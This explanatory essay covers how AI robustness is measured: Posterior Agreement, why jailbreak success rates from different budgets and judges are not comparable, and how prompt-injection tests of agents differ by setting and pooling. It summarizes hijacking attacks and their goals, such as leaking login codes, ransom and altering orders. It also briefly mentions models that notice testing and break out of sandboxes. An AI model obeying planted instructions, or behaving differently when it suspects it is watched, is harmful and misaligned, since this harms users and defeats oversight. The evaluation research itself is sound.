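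The unlimited attack that Athalye and colleagues use to detect a stalled search can also check a score for accuracy under attack, because accuracy should fall to zero when the perturbation has no limit. Accuracy should also fall as the limit on the perturbation rises. Passing these checks shows that the search works, but not that the score predicts harm, as the stop sign tests showed.

### Posterior Agreement as an alternative to accuracy

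*Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (Carvalho, Jiménez Rodríguez et al., 2025) argues that a robustness measure should not rise as the shift gets stronger, and should distinguish models only by how they respond to the shift. Accuracy violates the second condition because it gives different scores to a perfect classifier and one that never changes its answer, although neither responds to the shift. Accuracy also ignores confidence, so a correct prediction that a perturbation almost changes counts as much as one it hardly affects.

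Their measure, Posterior Agreement (PA), compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the original and changed versions of each input:

$$\mathrm{PA}=\max_{\beta\ge 0}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\Big(K\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_{ij}\,p'_{ij}\Big)$$

- $N$ is the number of inputs and $K$ the number of classes.
- $p_{ij}$ is the probability of class $j$ for the original version of input $i$, and $p'_{ij}$ the probability for the changed version.
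- $\beta$ (unrelated to the baseline above) adjusts the model's confidence on all inputs together. At zero, every class is equally likely, and higher values make the probabilities more extreme.

The score runs from 0 to $\log K$. Suppose a model with two classes is equally confident in every answer and changes one answer in ten. Raising $\beta$ improves the agreement on the nine unchanged answers but worsens it on the changed one. The best $\beta$ gives a PA of 0.37, compared with a maximum of $\log 2\approx0.69$. The score would be lower if the model were more confident in the answers it changed than in the others.

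PA needs no correct labels, so a hospital could calculate it before anyone had confirmed the diagnoses. But it needs two versions of each input and the model's underlying scores, so comparing different patients at two hospitals wouldn't be enough. PA also gives the constant classifier the maximum score, so evaluators have to report accuracy alongside it. Carvalho and colleagues note that their derivation covers only a finite set of possible classifiers and doesn't account for how complex that set is.

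They compared PA with the attack failure rate (one minus the attack success rate) on six classifiers of small photographs. When only a few images were attacked, the undefended model looked more robust by the failure rate than by PA. This may be because most images were still clean, and undefended models tend to be more accurate on those. On ImageNet, the two measures ranked the models in the same order.

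Some evidence also supports PA's predictive validity. The researchers trained networks on images of digits in which colour partly predicted the correct label, then chose among versions saved during training. Choosing by PA instead of accuracy usually raised accuracy on shifted images, by up to 16.6 points, but in a few cases lowered it by up to 2.8 points.

The dose-and-response evidence is mixed. In another experiment with digits, Carvalho and colleagues changed up to five properties of each image, such as colour, position and size. With all five changed, accuracy fell further, but PA stayed about the same or rose slightly. They take this as evidence that robustness and performance are different things. However, a rise would break their own first condition, unless the fifth change did not make the shift stronger for these models. They deliberately gave no general definition of a shift's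 strength, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

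## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Two attack success rates are comparable if they measure the same quantity and do so accurately. Published comparisons often fail to meet one of these conditions. One attack may get hundreds of attempts and the other only one, or the evaluation may misclassify one system's answers more often than another's. Most of the evidence concerns jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a language model comply with requests that its developer trained it to refuse.

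### A rate as an estimate of a probability

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish a result from a claim. If attack T succeeds on 65% of a list of requests and attack C on 40%, that is a fact about one experiment. The claim that T is the better attack also covers requests and responses outside the experiment. For that claim, the attack success rate (ASR) is only an estimate. The quantity it is meant to estimate, called the estimand, is the probability that an attack achieves a goal.

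To define that probability, an evaluator has to specify a threat model with three parts:

- **The success criterion** states which responses count as failures of the system. In the test, a judge applies it. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model.
- **The distribution of goals** states which harmful requests matter and how often each kind comes up. A fixed list of test prompts stands in for it.
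- **The conditions** state what the attacker knows, can change and can afford.

The evaluator also needs a rule for combining several attempts at the same goal. An ASR usually gives the share of goals achieved, not the share of attempts that succeeded, so a more lenient rule raises the rate even if the attack and the system stay the same.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two estimands are worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one would fail this condition, however many patients took part. The second, measurement validity, is construct validity applied to attacks, and requires that each ASR accurately measure its estimand. An earlier workshop paper by the same team, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*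 (Chouldechova et al., 2024), advised more bluntly against comparing ASRs across time, settings or systems.

### One attempt or 392

The formula for false traffic signs also applies to jailbreaks. If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p=0.01$, the result is 1% for one attempt, 39% for 49 attempts and 98% for 392.

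The last figure comes from a published comparison by Huang and colleagues, which Chouldechova and colleagues examine. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 0.89 for their method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an established attack called GCG, both on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. For each goal, they used their own method to sample 392 responses, eight under each of 49 settings of the model, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. With GCG, they generated one response per goal. The 0.89 therefore estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 0.31 estimates how often a single response does.

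Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but we can't tell from these numbers. GCG produces a series of 500 altered prompts for each goal, so the researchers could have run a fairer test by trying 392 of them and counting the goal as achieved if any worked.

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the Generation Exploitation experiment with the same 100 prompts, but drew 49 responses instead of eight under each setting. This let them calculate a single-attempt rate and a best-of-49 rate for every setting. On the 13B model, the single-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model picks its words), but the best-of-49 rate rose steadily as the settings became more random. On the smaller 7B model, the single-attempt rate also rose noticeably with temperature, so the settings themselves mattered more.

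A constant average can hide a large change in how the successes are distributed. The table shows three invented cases with 100 prompts each.

| Success probability per attempt | Single-attempt rate | Best-of-49 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for 20 prompts, 0 for the other 80 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.80 for 20 prompts, 0.05 for the other 80 | 20% | 94% |
| 0.20 for all 100 prompts | 20% | almost 100% |

In the first case, repeating a prompt doesn't change the result, because each prompt either always works or never does. In the second, the 80 difficult prompts, which never worked in the first case, have a small chance of success on each attempt, and 49 attempts are enough for most of them to succeed. The replication showed a similar change. As the temperature rose, the success probability fell for many prompts, but for a larger number it rose from practically zero to slightly above zero.

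### Rankings that depend on the budget

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this distribution directly. They assume that the success probabilities of the prompts follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For a large number of attempts $N$, the rate is then approximately

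$$\mathrm{ASR}(N)\approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The smaller $\alpha$ is, the more prompts have a success probability close to zero, and the more slowly the remaining failures disappear. With $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=4$, a single attempt succeeds 9% of the time and 100 attempts about 73% of the time. If every prompt had the average probability of 9%, 100 attempts would almost never fail.

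The ranking of two attacks with different values of $\alpha$ can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini had a lower ASR than another with a single attempt but a higher one with 15, so a ranking of them should specify the number of attempts.

The model could also help to compare studies that used different budgets. From 100 attempts per prompt, it predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. However, the model requires the results of individual attempts, which many papers don't publish, and its fitted values apply only to one combination of attack, system, judge and prompts.

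Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, produced a larger reversal by changing the number of responses allowed per goal. On the model Vicuna, one attack scored 32% with one response per goal, while a second scored 64% with up to 25. When both could use at most five, the first scored 66% and the second 16%. This change may not explain the whole reversal, because the second attack also went from five separate searches to one. Attacks with the same response limit can also differ in effort, since some make many extra calls to other models.

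Papers can use the same name for different rates. Some use "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one version of an attack works, while others use it for the ASR of the single version that works best across all goals. If two versions each work on a different half of the goals, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

### The same request, asked again

Studies often compare an attack with a baseline, the original request alone. This comparison is unfair if the attack gets 50 attempts and the baseline gets only one. Chouldechova and colleagues found this difference in a study by Chu and colleagues, which tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. Chouldechova's team sent the study's original requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In Chu's study, the best of the 17 methods had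 scored 88% on that model, and most had scored below 60%.

The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so the five-point gap means little. The temperature was also far above ordinary settings, and some of the successes could be garbled text that the judge misclassified as compliance. Nguyen and colleagues also sent plain requests to Llama 2 7B, using a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they ran. With one response per request, none of the 50 requests succeeded. With 100 responses per request, 50% of the requests succeeded at least once according to their strictest judge, and about 42% did according to an informal check by hand. Repeating a plain request is evidently a strong attack on its own, so a new method tested over many attempts should have to outperform it.

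### Mistakes by the judge

Suppose that a share $a$ of the responses really are successful attacks. The judge correctly flags some of these, and the share it flags is its true positive rate (TPR). It also wrongly flags some of the others, and that share is its false positive rate (FPR). The expected ASR is the sum of the two groups it flags:

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR})=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot a+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-a)$$

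In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems are equally vulnerable and the judge is equally accurate on both, but their attack success rates (ASRs) differ by 14 points. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the others and show two ways of correcting the ASR.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate $a$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
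| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| ASR multiplied by precision | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| ASR corrected with both error rates | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The judge's mistakes on system A are mostly missed successes, while its mistakes on system B are mostly failed attacks counted as successes. This creates a false difference by making A's attack success rate look too low relative to B's. The judge's accuracy can't reveal the problem because both kinds of mistake lower it equally. More test prompts would make the false difference look more certain.

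A judge can make more mistakes on one model than on another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who noticed that their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's particular way of responding safely for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, which reverses the order of the two models.

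Judges can also favour one kind of attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a less common language and the response back into English. These attacks had an average ASR of 96.0%, the highest of eight attack types, when the judge looked only for refusal phrases. Their average was 2.7%, the lowest, when the judge was a language model that also rated how specific and convincing each response was. Of 50 final responses checked from Vicuna, 31 merely translated the request, without refusing it or providing any help.

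### Correcting for the judge

Solving the equation for $a$ gives an estimate of the true rate:

$$a=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

The corrected rate is 0.50 for both systems in the table. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a correction based on these error rates, with a confidence interval. The interval is important because the correction divides by $\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$, which magnifies random error when that difference is small. In the table, the difference is 0.60, so an error of three points in the ASR becomes five points in the corrected rate.

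*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses a simpler correction that multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are real successes. This removes the false positives but doesn't restore the successes that the judge missed. In the table, it gives 0.38 and 0.45, so the two systems still look different. The researchers had little choice, because they collected human labels only for responses that one judge had already flagged. Other judges' accuracy on these responses varied with the model and the attack, and averaged only slightly better than chance. That result applies to difficult cases, because the sample left out the many refusals that any judge would recognise.

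According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the raw rate is unbiased only if the judge is perfect. An imperfect judge can still give the right rate by luck, if its missed successes and false positives cancel out. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges with human labels and found one whose errors nearly cancelled. On 330 responses, of which 73 were real successes, the JailbreakBench judge had an accuracy of 85.5% and a precision of 64.7%. These figures imply that it flagged 85 responses, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 successes. Its ASR would be 25.8%, less than four points above the true 22.1%, although more than a third of the successes it reported were false. On another system, the two kinds of error might not offset each other.

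JADES, the best judge in Mu's comparison, had false positive rates of 3.9% and 5.8% on the two datasets. One of the datasets came from JADES's developers, but JADES also ranked first on the other.

Repeated attempts make false positives much more damaging. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, a system that never complied could have a best-of-392 ASR of 98% ($1 - 0.99^{392}$). Real errors are probably not independent, because a judge that classifies one refusal correctly will usually classify similar ones correctly. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that an attack making up to 10,000 attempts per goal benefited disproportionately from false positives. When Nguyen and colleagues sent the plain requests 100 times, the refusal-phrase judge reported success on every request, and some of the responses were incoherent. To correct a best-of-$K$ rate,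 an evaluator needs the judge's error rates for the whole procedure, including the step that selects a response, rather than for single responses.

### Prompts that break no rule

An ASR can also be wrong because the test prompts are not harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts that were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Without any jailbreak, models complied with 31% to 52% of them, and with up to 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many were harmless. One in the adult content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

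They compared the ten prompts on political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying would clearly break the policy for one prompt and clearly not break it for two, and the other seven were borderline. Many of the prompts asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign emails, without giving the details it would need to do so. A model that says yes, or asks which campaign, has not yet produced any campaign material. Chu and colleagues had reported an ASR above 0.80 in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as evidence that jailbreaks worked despite OpenAI's ban, but results on these prompts don't support that conclusion.

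Harmless prompts can also distort a comparison between systems. Suppose three of ten test prompts are harmless. A system that answers those three and refuses the rest has an ASR of 30%, while a system that refuses all ten has an ASR of zero. The second system's ASR is lower only because it refuses harmless prompts, which makes it less helpful but no safer.

ASRs for different categories of harm are also hard to compare, because nobody has made the prompts equally difficult. A higher ASR for adult content than for crime may only mean that the adult content prompts were milder. If the prompts in both categories came from real users, the comparison would at least show which kind of failure is more common in use.

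*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two widely used prompt sets with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But most real users are not attackers, so the test prompts could still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that would settle this.

### Advice, and who has followed it

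Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that evaluators define what they are measuring and choose estimands that support the claim they want to make. They also recommend checking that complying with each test prompt would count as a failure, reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and attack, and correcting the attack success rate where those error rates differ.

Two attack success rates can be compared only if they measure the same thing. Using the same procedure on both systems does not guarantee this, because one developer may have trained its system on the test prompts. Sometimes the procedures need to differ. An evaluator who compares toxic speech in English and French needs a common definition but different prompts and probably different judges.

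Evaluations from 2026 follow the advice in part. Nguyen and colleagues separate the choice of estimand from the accuracy of the judge, and recommend matched budgets and curves that show the ASR at each number of attempts. But they did not validate their own judge against independent labels or repeat the full experiment, and they tested three small models on 50 prompts. They therefore report the differences they observed without claiming statistical significance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* checks judges separately for each model and attack, which is the fourth recommendation, but it has no labels for the responses that its first judge rejected.

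Kaur accepts the criticisms but argues that safety tests can still support precise claims if evaluators report what they counted. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had led Claude 2 to give a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. However, Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, and did not report how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, so the rate per response could be as low as 0.24%. Comparing the 1.2% with another model's rate per response could therefore be wrong by a factor of five.

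Kaur also argues that a high ASR doesn't make an attack a good test of safety. Suppose an attack succeeds on 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. A failure is then nine times as likely on a safe system (90%) as on an unsafe one (10%). If the attack succeeds on 90% of both, its ASR on unsafe systems is the same, but a failure gives no evidence about whether a system is safe because it is equally likely on either kind. An evaluator needs both rates, and the rate for safe systems is hard to measure because doing so requires systems already known to be safe.

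None of this applies to red teaming (probing a system as an attacker would) when the goal is to find failures rather than measure how common they are. Chouldechova and colleagues agree that red teaming can produce valuable examples and reveal problems nobody had thought to look for. A single reproducible harmful response proves that the system can fail in that way, however many attempts it took, and a developer can start fixing the failure without knowing its rate.

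## How do test location and pooling change the results for AI agents?

Published hijacking rates for one AI agent range from 0.5% to 63%, depending on where the evaluators placed the test and how they pooled the results. Agents read text written by people other than their user, such as emails, web pages and code comments. If someone has planted instructions in that text, the agent may follow them instead of its user's, which is called hijacking or indirect prompt injection. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attributes the weakness to agents combining trusted instructions and outside data into a single input.

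### Four places to put the test

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's emails, and one email contains an instruction to send a contract to a stranger. An evaluator could look for the failure at four points:

- **The bare model.** The evaluator pastes the email into a prompt and checks whether the reply goes along with the planted instruction. The result describes the model's tendency to obey such text, but the model has no means of sending anything.
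- **The model with its tools.** The evaluator adds a simulated mailbox and checks whether the model tries to send the contract.
- **The product with its safeguards.** The developer's software may scan incoming text, block suspicious actions or ask the user to confirm them. The result describes what a customer gets, until the developer changes a safeguard.
- **The action finally taken.** The evaluator checks whether the contract reached the stranger. This is closest to the harm, but it also depends on the mail server and on whether the user was paying attention.

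The four can give very different numbers, as the detector and the car did in the stop sign tests. If the model tries to send the contract in 10% of runs and the safeguards stop 90% of those attempts, the product fails in 1% of runs. But an attacker who writes the email with the safeguards in mind may get more than 10% of attempts past them.

### NIST's tests of one model

CAISI tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024, using simulated tools in AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich. AgentDojo has four environments: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task and comes across planted text that directs it to a malicious one. It counts as hijacked if it completes the malicious task. The model had been among the most resistant in AgentDojo's own tests.

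The strongest attack already in the framework succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK government's AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this model, using a random subset of the workspace tasks. On the tasks they had held back, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the setting.

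CAISI also broke down the results by the attacker's goal. The five goals were to send a harmless email to an unknown recipient, run a malicious program, send out a login code, email a phishing message to everyone the user was meeting that day, and steal and delete the user's largest files before demanding a ransom. The success rate averaged 57%, but it was much higher for some goals and much lower for others. Attempts to run the malicious program succeeded often and had serious consequences. Attempts to steal data succeeded less often, but CAISI warns against neglecting them, because one success does far more damage than a harmless email.

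An average over goals ignores how harmful each goal is. In a hypothetical test with five goals, cutting the attack success rate for the harmless email from 90% to 40% lowers the average by 10 points, while eliminating a ransom attack that succeeds 10% of the time lowers it by only 2.

### What 25 attempts revealed

When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every case had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, the rate after 25 attempts would have been

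$$1-0.43^{25}\approx 0.9999999993$$

so practically every case would have failed. Instead, a fifth held out. Even a case with a 10% chance per attempt would hold out only 7% of the time, so most of those that did probably had a chance of a few per cent or less.

The two averages don't show whether those cases were safe or merely difficult. The table gives three invented distributions, each with a single-attempt rate of 57%.

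| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 25 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% in every case | 57% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 71% in four fifths of cases, zero in the rest | 57% | 80% | 80% |
| 100% in 56% of cases, 3.2% in the rest | 57% | 80% | 98% |

The second and third rows both fit CAISI's results. In the second row, an attacker gains nothing by continuing after 25 attempts, while in the third, nearly every case eventually fails. Distinguishing them would require the results for individual cases or a longer run of attempts.

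### 464 attackers and 13 models

A small team can develop only a limited number of attacks, so CAISI later helped analyse a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 attempts succeeded. Some coauthors work for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models were in the competition, but participants saw the models only under random names.

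CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants breached every model at least once, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A single breach proves that a working attack exists, while the success rate measures how often this group's attempts worked. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5. Even if only one attempt in 4,000 worked on a model, that many independent attempts would have a 95% chance of breaching it at least once. The fact that two heavily tested models were both breached therefore does little to show which is safer. A model with a low attack success rate is still vulnerable to an attacker who already has one of the attacks that work.

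The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated over all attempts or only submitted attacks. Participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and they submitted 67,634 attacks. The overall success rate is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues calculate it over attempts, which include early drafts that participants did not expect to work.

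An earlier competition, in spring 2025, had a similar overall success rate. The Decoder reported more than 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4%. The similar rates don't show that agents were equally robust at both events, because the models, scenarios and definition of success had all changed.

The later competition used an unusually strict definition of success. In most scenarios, the agent had to take the harmful action and also give the user a final reply that didn't reveal it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply, which gives the published 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, 23.7% of harmful attempts passed the reply check, so its published rate of 0.5% implies harmful actions in roughly 2% of attempts. The 16% and 2% are the relevant figures for a company that worries about deleted files, whether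 or not anyone notices straight away. Gemini's rate of harmful actions is about eight times that of Opus, while its published success rate is 17 times as high.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants saw the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. But the rates average over beginners and experts, and a skilled attacker could do better than the average participant even with less information. The researchers also warn, more convincingly, that effort was uneven across models and scenarios, so the rates don't measure security in deployment.

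### Tool use, coding and computer use

The competition tested three kinds of agent. Tool-use agents call functions such as "send email", coding agents work in software repositories, and computer-use agents look at screenshots and control a mouse and keyboard.

| Setting | All models that took part | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 4.82% | 0.6% | 8.9% |
| Computer use | 3.13% | 1.1% | 16.2% |
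| Coding | 2.51% | – | – |

With all models pooled, tool use was the weakest setting, but both models in the table were weaker in computer use. (The paper describes Opus 4.5 as the only exception to the general pattern, but its figures show that Gemini is one too.) The pooled results also cover different groups of models, because three of the 13 couldn't process images and so skipped computer use. One of these, Kimi K2, had an above-average overall rate of 4.8%, so leaving it out may have made computer use look safer.

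Coding had the lowest pooled rate. The researchers suggest that their coding scenarios, built from real transcripts, resembled the models' safety training data. If so, the low rate may not hold for coding work that resembles that data less.

### One model, six results

Pooling alone can make a large difference, as the results for Opus 4.5 show. The first three results below come from the competition and its follow-up tests. The others come from a separate Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

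| Attacks | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All competition attempts | Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% |
| All competition attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | 35.1% |
| 2,679 earlier successes against various models, run again | Attacks that succeeded | 2.5% |
| Benchmark of strong attacks | Success on one attempt | 4.7% |
| Benchmark of strong attacks | Success within 10 attempts | 33.6% |
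| Benchmark of strong attacks | Success within 100 attempts | 63% |

The 35.1% is 13 of 37 scenarios, which exclude four from a preliminary round. With 12,000 attempts, each scenario received about 324 on average. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, about 80% of the scenarios would have had at least one success, so the successes were concentrated in a few weak scenarios. The benchmark's successes were also concentrated. A 4.7% chance in every case would produce a 99% success rate within 100 attempts, well above the 63% observed.

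Rerunning the competition's 2,679 successful attacks against every model also changed the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the highest failure rate in the competition, but in the rerun it failed on 45% of attacks, less often than Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). The rerun is more uniform because every model faces the same attacks, apart from image-based ones that some models can't process. But most of the attacks had first succeeded against less robust models. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An evaluator who included more attacks that had broken robust models would get higher failure rates from the same systems.

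### Results with safeguards and without

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes tests of the model as an agent "without the additional safeguards we apply in production". The model did about as well as its predecessor, Opus 5, or better on every prompt injection test in the card, but Anthropic says that in some circumstances Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), summarizes the comparison as "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection". A buyer who reads only the announcement learns the overall direction of the results but not the exception.

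The predecessor's card has figures for repeated attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a Gray Swan benchmark in which attacks on Opus 5 had a success rate of 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. For the older Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%. Both models look very safe after one attempt, but allowing 15 raises the success rate about tenfold.

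The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on a browser agent in Anthropic's own software succeeded in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the ones that matter, up to 2.3% of such scenarios could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. The developer also chose the scenarios and attacks, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks that someone designs later against the finished product.

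Anthropic's February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 allows a direct comparison with and without safeguards. According to VentureBeat, no attack succeeded in a constrained coding environment within 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the model controlled a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, the rates were much higher:

| Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface | Attack success rate |
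|---|---|
| One attempt, without safeguards | 17.8% |
| Within 200 attempts, without safeguards | 78.6% |
| Within 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |

Moving from coding to the graphical interface raised the 200-attempt rate from zero to 78.6%, a much larger change than the 21.5-point drop to 57.1% from adding the safeguards. The rates of 78.6% and 57.1% match 11/14 and 8/14, so the test may have used as few as 14 scenarios. In that case, the safeguards protected three more scenarios, too few for a precise estimate of how much they help.

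A product test can measure more than one model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model but have different safeguards. When Fable's safeguards block a high-risk cybersecurity request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so a product test that includes such requests would partly measure the older model. Both versions also said more often than other recent Claude models that they suspected they were being tested, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

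OpenAI's product also differs from its bare model. OpenAI reports that it monitors all tool use in the external deployment of GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour. This monitoring is designed for misbehaviour that originates in the model, not specifically for hijacking, but it could catch some hijacked actions that a test of the model alone would count as failures.

Tests that follow an attack through to a real action are harder to arrange, but OpenAI ran one on an office vending machine managed by an AI agent. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trains to attack other models, achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an item to $0.50, listed an expensive new item at the same price and cancelled another customer's order. The test doesn't give a failure rate, but it shows that attacks practised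 in simulation could change prices and orders in a working business.

### What can't be compared across developers

In spring 2026, the large developers were publishing tests that differed too much to allow a common ranking. The table is based on a comparison by VentureBeat.

| Developer and model | Settings with a published injection test | Results for repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | Tool use, coding, computer use, browser | Yes, for up to 200 attempts |
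| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connectors (links to outside services) | No |
| Google, Gemini 3.x | None | No |
| Meta, Llama | Tool use in AgentDojo | No |

Two figures for the same model can look contradictory because they use different units. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the successor to GPT-5.5, exceeded 97% accuracy on several injection benchmarks. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reported a 20.0% attack success rate within 15 attempts for the same model. An accuracy of 97% leaves a 3% chance of failure per attempt. If that chance were the same in every case, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 37% of the time, so 20% is compatible with OpenAI's figure. The benchmarks also differ, so neither figure can be used to check the other.

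The choice of attacker matters just as much. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of the automated attacker GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the prompt instead of in outside data. But OpenAI trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks, so the figure mostly measures robustness to a threat the model was trained against. In a replica of the 13-model competition, GPT-Red succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 on 84% of scenarios, while human attackers succeeded on a small share of the same set.

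An outside evaluator can remove some of these differences by running the same test on every model. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker that Gray Swan launched later in 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest injection rates within 15 attacks, at 2.3% and 2.5%, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the conclusions.

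The tracker's figures are still hard to compare with older ones. Opus 5's 2.0% within 15 attempts is lower than the tracker's best result, but attacks improve and test sets change, so Opus 5 isn't necessarily the more robust model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the tracker used 15 different attacks, whereas CAISI repeated the same attack 25 times. Repeating an attack shows how much a model's behaviour varies by chance. Trying different attacks also shows how many kinds it can resist, so "within 15 attempts" can mean different things in two reports.

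Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, is particularly concerned about companies that download an open-weight model and run it themselves. They don't get the vendor's hosted safeguards, so unless they build their own, testing the model with its tools closely approximates testing their product. For a customer who buys a finished agent, the same test may overstate the risk if the safeguards work, or understate it if the agent has access to more tools than the evaluators provided.
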